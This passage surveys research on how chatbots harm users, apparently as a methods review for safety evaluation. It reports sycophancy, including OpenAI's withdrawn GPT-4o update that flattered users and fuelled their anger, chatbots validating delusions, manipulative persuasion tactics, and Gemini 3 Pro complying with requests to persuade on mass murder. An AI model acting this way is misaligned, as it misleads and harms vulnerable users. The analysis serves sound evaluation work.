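Companies hold records of far more conversations than any trial could collect. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude during one week in December 2025 for *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic. They looked for three ways a conversation could leave someone worse off: the person comes to believe something false, adopts a value judgement that isn't really their own, or acts against their own values.

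A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and ones where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. For example, leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected counts as mild distortion of reality, and confirming a belief in a government plot counts as severe. If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had occurred, such as the user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

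| Kind of distortion | A severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

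Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort reality. The number of people affected depends on how those conversations are spread among users. If each user has ten conversations a week and the severe ones fall at random, about a third of users would have at least one in a year. If the severe ones instead come in runs of 50 from the same person, fewer than 1 per cent of users would. For privacy reasons, the researchers analysed single conversations rather than users' histories, so they can't tell which estimate is closer.

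OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this figure includes people who were already ill when they opened ChatGPT. No study described here has measured how often a chatbot causes a severe episode in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

Classification errors also matter more when the harm being counted is rare. More than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If the procedure wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about the same as the figure for distorted beliefs that took hold. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual distortion a probable lower bound, since few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. That is a good reason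 to expect missed cases, but false alarms would raise the figures.

Sharma and colleagues explain the word "potential" by comparing the user to a patient. Relying on a doctor creates a risk of being misled, but it isn't a harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interest. Similarly, someone who asks Claude whether they were wrong in a quarrel may ignore its verdict or may have already reached the same view. The transcript doesn't show what they valued beforehand or what they did afterwards.

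Some users reported the outcome. Some sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". Others adopted conspiracy theories and then ended relationships or confronted supposed plotters, and most of these users expressed no regret. Even these reports don't show what would have happened without Claude, since some of the same people might have ended the relationship anyway.

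The study is more reliable as a guide to where researchers should look. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. The figure was under 1 per cent for conversations about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. When beliefs were at risk, it was usually because Claude validated what the user already thought, and rarely because it invented facts. This fits the Bayesian account of how selective agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner.

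Users seldom objected. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. The share of such conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, since the people submitting ratings may have changed over that period.

### Nineteen people's transcripts

Searches of company logs show a little about each of many unknown people, while donated transcripts give a long record of a few people known to have come to harm. For *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) obtained 390,447 messages from 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. Many of these people belonged to a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Common delusions were that the chatbot was conscious, or that the user had made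 a great scientific or mystical discovery.

A language model labelled 15.3 per cent of the users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. These totals don't show who was leading whom, so the researchers built a statistical model of the order of the messages.

In the model, every delusional message gives later messages a push towards delusion, and the push then fades. After *k* turns, its remaining strength is:

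β × *e*^(−λ*k*)

Here β is the initial strength of a delusional message's influence, and λ is how quickly that influence fades. If new delusional messages arrive before the influence of earlier ones has faded, the effects add up. The researchers estimated β and λ for four paths of influence. Strength is in log-odds, a scale on which adding 0.69 doubles the odds that a message endorses a delusion. Half-lives, the time it takes the influence to fall by half, are counted in turns taken by whoever is being influenced.

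| Path of influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot at first, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user started weaker but was the larger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's accumulated influence on itself was the greatest, and on average it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. The averages for the other three kinds of influence are too uncertain to rank.

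This suggests that a chatbot keeps a delusion going partly by staying consistent with its earlier replies. Some models did this when testers gave them a 116-message delusional history. Mehta and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply as well as whether it avoids giving one.

To test whether the chatbots influenced the users at all, the researchers removed the path from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. It fit far worse (the test statistic was 2,988, and anything above about 8 would have been statistically significant). Past chatbot messages therefore helped predict what users wrote next, beyond what the users' own past messages predicted. Economists call this *Granger causality*.

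One event can help predict another without causing it, as a falling barometer helps predict a storm. Suppose a user hasn't slept for three days and is growing more convinced of a plot. Their messages become more insistent, the chatbot agrees, and their next message goes further. The chatbot's agreement came before this escalation, but the lack of sleep might have caused it anyway. The model can't rule this out, because its data show only whether each message endorsed a delusion, not how insistent the message was or how the user had slept.

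Randomly assigning how the chatbot replies would solve the problem, but Mehta and colleagues rule out such an experiment as unethical.

The labels may also exaggerate the influence. The language model read each message together with the three before it, so an emphatic chatbot reply could have made the model more likely to label the user's next message as delusional. Human raters agreed only moderately about which messages were delusional.

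All 19 people had experienced a delusional episode. The study included no one who began a similar conversation but did not become delusional, so it can't show how the two groups differ or how common either outcome is.

### Linking transcripts to health

Words are an unreliable sign of a person's mental state, so more transcripts wouldn't fix every weakness. Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, argues that two users can write much the same thing when one is calm and open to doubt and the other is agitated and certain. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while others whose thoughts seem wholly detached from reality are no danger to anyone. Even when every reply looks safe, a user can also deteriorate by losing sleep, withdrawing from other people or using the chatbot compulsively.

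This objection applies to both the Claude logs and the delusion model. Both rely on a language model to classify the text, and a better classifier would still have only the text as evidence.

Morrin proposes measuring the person as well. After a short conversation, researchers could ask how certain the user feels, whether they would still consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue the conversation. They could then record how the user slept that night. These questions are easy enough to add to an ordinary trial, and the answers could reveal signs of trouble long before anyone has a crisis.

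Morrin proposes tracking the crises themselves with a surveillance system like those doctors use for other health risks. Clinicians would report suspected cases, and patients could agree to donate their transcripts and link them to their health records. Researchers would then know about hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm, rather than inferring them from chats.

Such a system could replace anecdotes with counts, but a count of cases isn't enough to estimate risk. Some people develop psychosis every year whether or not they use a chatbot, and many of them will now have used one. Researchers would also need to know how many similar people use chatbots, and how often similar people who don't use them develop psychosis. Even then, people may use a chatbot more because they are becoming ill. Records of when heavy use began and when the first symptoms appeared would help, though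 they would have the same limits as the timing of messages.

Morrin also suggests recruiting people through this system for low-risk studies. These could include supervised experiments that compare chatbot settings, such as levels of sycophancy or ways of ending a worrying conversation. An abrupt refusal might itself do harm. Evidence from psychotherapy and crisis lines links sudden endings to worse outcomes, but no one has tested whether this is also true of chatbots.

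### Letting a chatbot settle a belief

Some gradual changes would never appear in a health record. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe what happens when people let an AI system settle what they believe. The researchers compare this to saving passwords on a computer instead of memorising them, except that beliefs also guide what people do and what else they come to believe.

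*Belief offloading* occurs when a person adopts a belief because of what the system wrote, reasons or acts on it, and keeps doing so over time and in other situations. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help word a message to their partner, and it adds that the partner has been inconsiderate. Help with the wording is ordinary assistance. The remark leads to belief offloading if the user believes it, starts an argument because of it, and from then on treats the partner as someone who doesn't respect them.

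Asking a chatbot to gather the arguments for and against a policy doesn't count if the user still makes up their own mind. Guingrich and colleagues call this kind of use delegation.

They don't offer a tested measure, and existing studies capture only parts of the process. The advice trial recorded whether people said they had acted on the advice, but not whether they still held the belief behind the action. The Claude study found users who asked for moral verdicts, but couldn't track whether those users continued to believe the verdicts. Evidence that a belief lasted wouldn't be enough to show harm, since what people learn from a good textbook also lasts and guides their actions.

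A trial could cover all three conditions. Researchers would choose a question that was new to participants and had two defensible answers, then randomly assign which answer the chatbot favoured. They would record a decision that depended on the answer, and some weeks later ask participants to make a different decision without the chatbot.

To distinguish offloading from learning, researchers could tell some participants that a fact behind the chatbot's answer was wrong, and tell others only that the chatbot now gives the opposite answer. People who had weighed the reasons should respond mainly to the correction, while people who had offloaded the belief should respond mainly to the chatbot's reversal. Researchers could also give another group the same answer in a printed article, to test whether chatbots encourage offloading more than older sources do.

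## Can cheaper tests predict what happens to real users?

A trial of belief offloading would take weeks and hundreds of participants, so a cheaper test would help if it could forecast the trial's results. A test's *predictive validity* is how well its score forecasts the effect that researchers measure in people. Researchers can establish this only by running the human study as well and comparing the results, however realistic the test looks.

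A test with a consistent error can still be useful. If a test always overstates users' accuracy by 20 percentage points, it makes every chatbot look safer than it is, but it still ranks chatbots correctly, and a developer can subtract the 20 points. A test that is right on average but wrong about which chatbots or situations are dangerous is less useful, because no simple correction will fix it.

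### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues tried to predict the results of their own medical trial, in which people with a chatbot did worse at naming relevant conditions than people without one. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions as the trial's ten scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the matching questions with the results of the people who had used that model.

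The models mostly scored above 60 per cent, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. Their users scored lower than the models did on the exam in all 30 combinations of model and scenario when naming conditions, and in 26 of the 30 when choosing a course of action. In several cases, the model scored above 80 per cent on the exam while its users scored below 20 per cent. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so a model's exam score for a scenario was a poor predictor of how well its users would do.

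For the second comparison, a language model played the patient. It received the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same questions as the human participants. The team ran each combination of scenario and chatbot ten times, making 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of them, compared with under 34.5 per cent for people using the chatbots and 94.9 per cent for the chatbots alone. The simulation therefore reproduced roughly half of the drop in accuracy seen with people. It reproduced none of the drop for the course of action, which the simulated patients got right 57.3 per cent of the time and the chatbots alone 56.3 per cent.

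The simulated patients' choices also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. This is presumably because a model given the same text ten times describes the symptoms in much the same way each time. A developer who saw ten successes out of ten would have no warning that many real users would fail.

To check whether the simulation could still show which scenarios were hard, the researchers plotted human accuracy against simulated accuracy for each chatbot's ten scenarios and fitted a straight line. The slope is how many points human accuracy rises, on average, for each extra point of simulated accuracy.

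| Chatbot | Slope for course of action | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (± 0.25) | −0.01 (± 0.34) |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 (± 0.31) | −0.17 (± 0.29) |
| Command R+ | 0.20 (± 0.38) | −0.01 (± 0.51) |

If the simulated patients' scores differ by 30 points between two scenarios, people's scores would also differ by 30 points on average with a slope of 1, by about 10 with a slope of 0.33, and hardly at all with a slope near zero. In the last case, using the simulated scores to forecast human ones would be no better than guessing the human average every time.

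Each line is fitted to only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide. They are consistent with a modest relationship but rule out a slope of 1. The all-or-nothing results also flatten the slopes for the course of action by spreading the simulated scores out to 0 and 100. Because the lines compare scenarios, they can't show whether simulated patients would identify the safest of several chatbots, which developers often want to know.

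### Turning a benchmark into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) reports a larger comparison. It gave Prolific workers 396 questions on maths, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and let them ask a chatbot for help in any way they liked. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

When researchers tested a model alone and made it reply with a single letter, its accuracy in a subject differed from its users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. The gap fell to 10 points when the model could answer freely. But on individual questions, the correlation between the model's free-answer accuracy and its users' accuracy was still only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been at least 0.88 if users' accuracy on each question had matched the model's.

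The benchmark ranked the two models correctly but overstated the gap between them. GPT-4o led by 25 points when the models answered freely on their own. Its lead shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they tried the question themselves first. A company that relied on the benchmark alone could have misjudged whether the better model was worth its extra cost.

Only 34 per cent of conversations followed the pattern the benchmark assumes, in which the user copies out the question almost word for word, receives an answer and submits it. In others, users asked a related question or left out something essential. The researchers examined more than 300 conversations in which the user submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in just 36 per cent of them. Users also caught some of the chatbots' mistakes,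 especially the weaker model's, which helps to explain why the gap narrowed.

### Simulated users are too easy to please

Simulated users should capture some of this, but they tend to be more cooperative than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in a benchmark for customer-service chatbots. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short and 15 per cent were polite, compared with 1 and 49 per cent when GPT-4o played the customer. Simulators also tended to supply all the details at once and rarely complained. The service chatbot completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people, but up to 77.8 per cent with simulators.

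More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. A prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behavior more lifelike, but lowered its overall resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

The result can also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o completed 67.0 per cent of the same benchmark's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

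They then gave people 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the simulated user's success rate ranged evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The simulated average was therefore 50 per cent, close to the 45.2 per cent that American participants achieved. The match was much worse at individual levels of difficulty. People succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where the simulated user had always failed, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60 per cent of runs. Part of this mismatch is a statistical artefact, because the team had sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. Some tasks failed all five runs by chance and would do better if tried again.

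The average also hid a difference between groups. Success was 50.6 per cent for speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated figure, but 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated success for the second group by about 11 points.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tests whether models can simulate people changing their minds, which is very different from completing an order. Models read other people's messages in a social media debate and revised their position, and the researchers compared the changes with those of matched human participants. None of the models could reproduce people's starting opinions, and without them the changes of opinion were wrong too. Some models' changes became statistically indistinguishable from people's,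 but only when the researchers supplied realistic starting opinions. This seriously limits the use of simulated users in tests of sycophancy, because the user's starting opinion determines what the chatbot agrees with.

### Can training make simulators more realistic?

Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on the real conversations about 237 of their questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows the correlation, across questions, between each method's accuracy and real users' accuracy.

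| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single-letter answers | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free answers | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, instructions only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Adding a conversation with the untrained simulator made the test look more realistic, but it predicted real users' results less well than the model answering freely on its own, because the simulator made too few human mistakes. Training the simulator fixed much of this, although for Llama it was only slightly better than free answers. The training and test questions involved the same two chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show that the simulator would work for a new one.

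The most favourable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations in which people used nine models for maths tutoring or writing a document. In 35 per cent of cases where two people worked on the same problem with the same tutor, only one got the right answer. To account for differences between users, the researchers gave the user simulator a profile of each real person, including the length of their messages and how they gave feedback. This raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the chatbots from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5.33 or $6.50 for a human one.

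Those correlations are for averages over groups of conversations, which are easier to forecast than individual results. The profiles also came from the same conversations that the simulator was imitating. A bigger problem for safety testing is that the simulator forecast users' ratings. In the experiment on quarrels, people gave higher ratings to the chatbot that endorsed their behaviour, so a developer who relied on even a perfect forecast of satisfaction could end up with a more sycophantic chatbot.

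Other attempts to simulate users have had mixed results. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained to act as users resemble people more closely than ordinary assistants told to act as users. But the four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on their index, compared with 76.0 for the best general-purpose model and 92.7 for humans. The researchers suspect that the specialised models struggled to follow complicated instructions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a more practical standard, training assistants on conversations with different simulators and then testing those assistants with people.

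A test can also be "validated" without predicting any effect on users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes an LLM judge that looked for worrying replies in simulated mental-health conversations. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with individual clinicians' ratings, slightly higher than the 0.41 between pairs of clinicians. This supports using the judge in place of a clinician to rate transcripts, but it doesn't show that users who receive the worst-rated replies come to more harm.

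### A cheap score that did track the human effect

The results of the experiment on 30 decisions are more encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann had an LLM judge rate the chatbot's first reply to each of their standard opening messages, with no participant involved. For each task, they compared the share of points in the replies that supported the user's leaning with what happened to real participants' choices. For every extra ten percentage points of support, the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 0.07 standard deviations wider. A pattern this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004).

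In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the number of manipulative messages did not consistently predict persuasion, so it probably matters what evaluators count. Presenting arguments for only one side seems to help change people's decisions, but a chatbot can make someone feel guilty without convincing them of anything.

Even this score could not have replaced the human experiment, because it predicted the relative size of the effect but not its direction. A developer who saw only the ordinary chatbot's score would probably have expected choices to move apart, but they moved closer together. A straight line through the averages for the two versions of the chatbot suggests that the narrowing would stop at about 80 per cent support. This threshold is a rough estimate, and calculating it required the human data.

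Conlon and Schwardmann also used the score to argue that other companies' chatbots would have similar effects. This is a reasonable guess, but they established the link between the score and the effects by comparing tasks, using two underlying models. No participants talked to the other 54 models.

### Testing the link once and the behaviour often

Ibrahim and colleagues propose a compromise between relying on benchmarks and running a human study for every model. Researchers first use a human experiment to confirm that a model's behaviour affects people in a particular way. Evaluators can then cheaply test new models for that behaviour. Doctors do something similar when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting to count strokes.

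To test a score for one-sided advice, researchers would randomly assign people to more or less one-sided versions of a chatbot and measure their decisions. They would then check whether the score predicts the results for tasks and chatbots they had not used to develop it. If it does, a developer could score each new version automatically and run human studies only on versions that cross a threshold.

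Checking the forecast across chatbots is expensive because each chatbot counts as only one data point. If researchers tested ten and found a correlation of 0.6 between the score and the measured harm, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so there might be no relationship. If each group needs 960 people, as in the loan example, ten chatbots and a control group would take more than 10,000 participants. Comparing many tasks with one or two models costs much less, but it doesn't show whether the link holds for other models.

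A test that once predicted what happened to real users may not do so for a different model, group of users or subject. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that trials of AI-assisted diagnosis support conclusions only about the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that the researchers tested.

A new model is a reason to check a test's predictions again, because it may cause the same harm in a way the test misses. For example, it could give equal numbers of arguments for and against the user's view but choose weak ones against. This is more likely if the developer has trained the model to improve its score, because training can change the features the judge counts without changing the ones that influence people. New users may also react differently to the same behaviour, as participants in India did in the manipulation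 study. A new subject can matter as much, since the profile that gave the best forecasts for tutoring in SimulatorArena did not give the best ones for writing. Changing the simulated user or the LLM judge is also a reason to check again, because a different simulator changed GPT-4o's success rate by nine points.

Researchers can check again without repeating the whole study. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing systems broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes both easy and hard cases. Researchers would report whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same. For interaction harms, the smaller study would also have to measure what participants believed or decided afterwards, because a ranking based on task completion or user satisfaction could stay the same while the harm changed.

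## How do developers and regulators use these studies?

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

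OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

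The company had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | No test specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by staff experts | How the model feels to talk to | Some said it felt slightly off, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style |
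| A/B test, which gives some users the new version | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' unease outweighed good scores and satisfied users. It released the update, a decision it now calls wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

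OpenAI's A/B test was in some ways better than most experiments in the research literature, because its participants were real users with their own problems and the company could compare them with people who still had the old version. But it measured users' approval. In the experiment on quarrels, people preferred the chatbot that endorsed their behaviour, and it left them less willing to make amends. A company should therefore expect a model that does this kind of harm to get good ratings. OpenAI could have asked both groups a week later what they had decided and whether they regretted it.

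Still, the episode is a better argument for a quick benchmark than for a long human trial. The sycophancy was obvious enough in the replies that OpenAI recognised it within two days, and an automated test could probably have caught it in hours. The company was already researching emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but had not made that research part of its release process.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to that process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when the A/B results look good. It planned to give experts' impressions more weight, publish the known limitations of both small and large updates, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. But volunteers may differ from ordinary users, and their feedback is another measure of approval. None of these changes commits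 OpenAI to measuring how its models affect users' beliefs or decisions.

### A threshold for manipulation

Google has gone further by including harmful manipulation in its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for judging whether a new model could cause severe harm. The framework also covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each danger, Google defines a *critical capability level*, the point at which a model without extra safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. It also sets a lower alert threshold to give early warning.

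Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested whether a model reaches its threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. The company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative tactics it could use, and 189 read cards with arguments for one side. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate to a cause or sign a petition.

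Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but the two models did not differ significantly from each other. The results were not close to the alert threshold, so Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. Google judged the model acceptable for release based on the results for all the dangers it tested.

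The human study mattered because its results differed from those of the model-centred test, which alone might have suggested that Gemini 3 Pro was more dangerous than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the model-centred test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often, both when instructed to and when simply asked to help a simulated user decide. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that the extra tactics made the model more effective, and relied mainly on the human results because the threshold concerns what a model can do to people.

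That reasoning is sound, but the study was small for the purpose. If the 421 chatbot users were split evenly between the two models, each group had about 210 people. With groups of that size, a difference must be at least about 14 percentage points, such as 43 versus 57 per cent, for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Gemini 3 Pro could have been noticeably more persuasive than its predecessor without the study showing it.

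The participants also came from one country. The petitions and donations match only the policy experiments in the larger study that Google DeepMind published the following March. In that study, the chatbot's advantage over the cards was much greater on finance, and people in India responded differently from people in the UK. Neither result was in the report that accompanied the release. The text of that report also gives no figure for the alert threshold, so an outsider can't easily tell how close the model came to it.

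The same model did much worse in a test by the research organisation FAR.AI. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests to persuade someone, including on mass murder. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied on plainly harmful topics, though they usually did when the topic was a conspiracy theory. This doesn't contradict Google's conclusion, because a model can argue for something terrible without being unusually good at convincing people. But a developer who looked only at the critical level would miss that its model complies with requests that other companies' models refuse, which it could fix by training the model to refuse them.

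Independent testers working with Google sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found that few of its responses were overtly harmful. FAR.AI's results were worse, but it asked the model directly for persuasion, which may explain much of the difference.

### What companies publish now

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists manipulation among the ways people could misuse a model. The company also discusses manipulation at greater length in its release reports. The report on Gemini 3 Pro covered it in about three pages, while the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter of about 14 pages, most of it on whether the model reached the critical level.

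Google could not rule out that its new model was approaching its thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the ability to evade oversight, according to a company summary that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The summary does not list manipulation, which suggests that Google was less worried about it. Mowshowitz also objects that Google compares the new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always comes out ahead. He considers sycophancy the clearest case. A company that chooses the comparison after seeing the scores can make almost any model look like an improvement.

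xAI also assesses manipulation in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), grouping it with cybersecurity and weapons as a dual-use capability, one with both legitimate and harmful uses.

OpenAI and Anthropic have contributed to major studies of what happens to users, but the chatbots studied were already public. OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on the month-long trial of ChatGPT, and Anthropic led the search of 1.5 million Claude conversations. Such research can influence the next model, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release the one it examines, and it doesn't establish in advance what result would have stopped that release. Google's alert threshold, though vague, at least commits the company to looking for a particular result.

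### What European law asks for

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or manipulative techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the ban applies only when these practices cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Manipulative techniques are banned only if they also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

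The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. Akbulut and colleagues think both the code and the Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. If they are right, a manipulative message that everyone ignores is a process harm but probably doesn't breach the ban.

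A regulator who suspects that a lender's chatbot is steering people into a ruinous loan can use an experiment to test whether the chatbot changes people's decisions. In the invented loan study, for example, the share choosing the loan rose by six percentage points. But an ethical study can't let participants take out a ruinous loan, so they only make a hypothetical choice or risk a small bonus.

The regulator would need other evidence to estimate the total harm. If a million people consulted the chatbot, a rise of six percentage points would mean 60,000 extra loans. People might be more careful with real money, which could halve the effect to 30,000. If one in 20 of those loans ended in bankruptcy, the chatbot would have caused 1,500 bankruptcies. Only the six points come from the experiment. The number of users has to come from the lender, the bankruptcy rate from financial records, and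 the adjustment for real money from a judgement that lawyers could dispute.

A study designed to avoid significant harm will therefore record none, however dangerous the chatbot is. If nobody in the loan study went bankrupt, that would not be evidence in the lender's favour. If the other estimates are credible, the study can still help to show that harm is *likely*, which is enough under Article 5.

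Akbulut and colleagues give two reasons besides ethics for measuring smaller harms. They want to detect forms of manipulation that may never significantly harm any one person, and small harms to many people may add up to a large harm to society. They also defend counting manipulative messages, because the model's behaviour is what a developer can reliably observe before release.

Google's critical level has the same gap between what a study can measure and what the threshold describes. It also serves a different purpose from European law. A chatbot that bankrupted 1,500 people might well break that law without causing harm "at severe scale", so a model that has not reached the critical level is not necessarily lawful.

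### Should testing with users come before release?

Bean and colleagues recommend testing chatbots systematically with human users before companies or health services offer them to the public for medical use. Their trial supports this recommendation, because the chatbots' results on exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict how poorly people would do when using them. Nature Asia's press release *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports their conclusion that current models are not ready for direct patient care.

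The kind of monitoring that caught the GPT-4o update also tends to miss medical mistakes. Someone who wrongly concludes that a severe headache is harmless closes the app and goes to bed. The company sees an ordinary conversation, perhaps with a thumbs-up, and never learns that the person needed an ambulance. By the time such cases appear in hospital records, many people may have received similar advice.

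Such a test also doesn't have to be slow or expensive. The Oxford team collected its data in under eight weeks. If each of the 1,800 answers from chatbot users had cost about $6, roughly the cost of a human conversation in SimulatorArena, the total would have been about $11,000. The staff who design and analyse a trial cost more than that, but the expense is small for a company releasing a product to millions of people. Google's study of Gemini 3 Pro shows that a company can test people's reactions to several versions of a model during development.

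Opponents of compulsory testing can point to the Oxford trial too. Its data collection ended in October 2024 and the results appeared in a journal in February 2026, when all three models were out of date. Most of that delay came after the experiment, and a company wouldn't need to wait for a journal. But even a quick trial is hard to fit into current release schedules. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. A 28-day trial of each would take up 40 per cent of the time between updates, and recruiting participants and analysing their answers would add to that.

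Delaying a change can cause harm when the new version is safer. On the Sunday after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions within hours to reduce the sycophancy. If a rule had required a human trial before every change, people would have kept using the more sycophantic version while the company tested the fix. A sensible rule would need an exception for urgent fixes, but companies would then have an incentive to describe other changes as urgent fixes.

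Monitoring after release can also find crises too rare to show up in a trial. If a crisis affects one user in 10,000, a company with 500 million weekly users will have thousands of cases in its records. OpenAI argues that its tests can't predict every issue and that real-world use helps it notice subtle changes in tone or style.

This is a good argument for monitoring, but monitoring depends on someone noticing signs of the harm. The GPT-4o update was easy to notice because it was so extreme. A smaller rise in sycophancy might have pleased users and drawn no complaints, much as Claude's users tended to approve of potentially harmful conversations. Monitoring works best when users know that something has gone wrong, and with medical advice they often don't.

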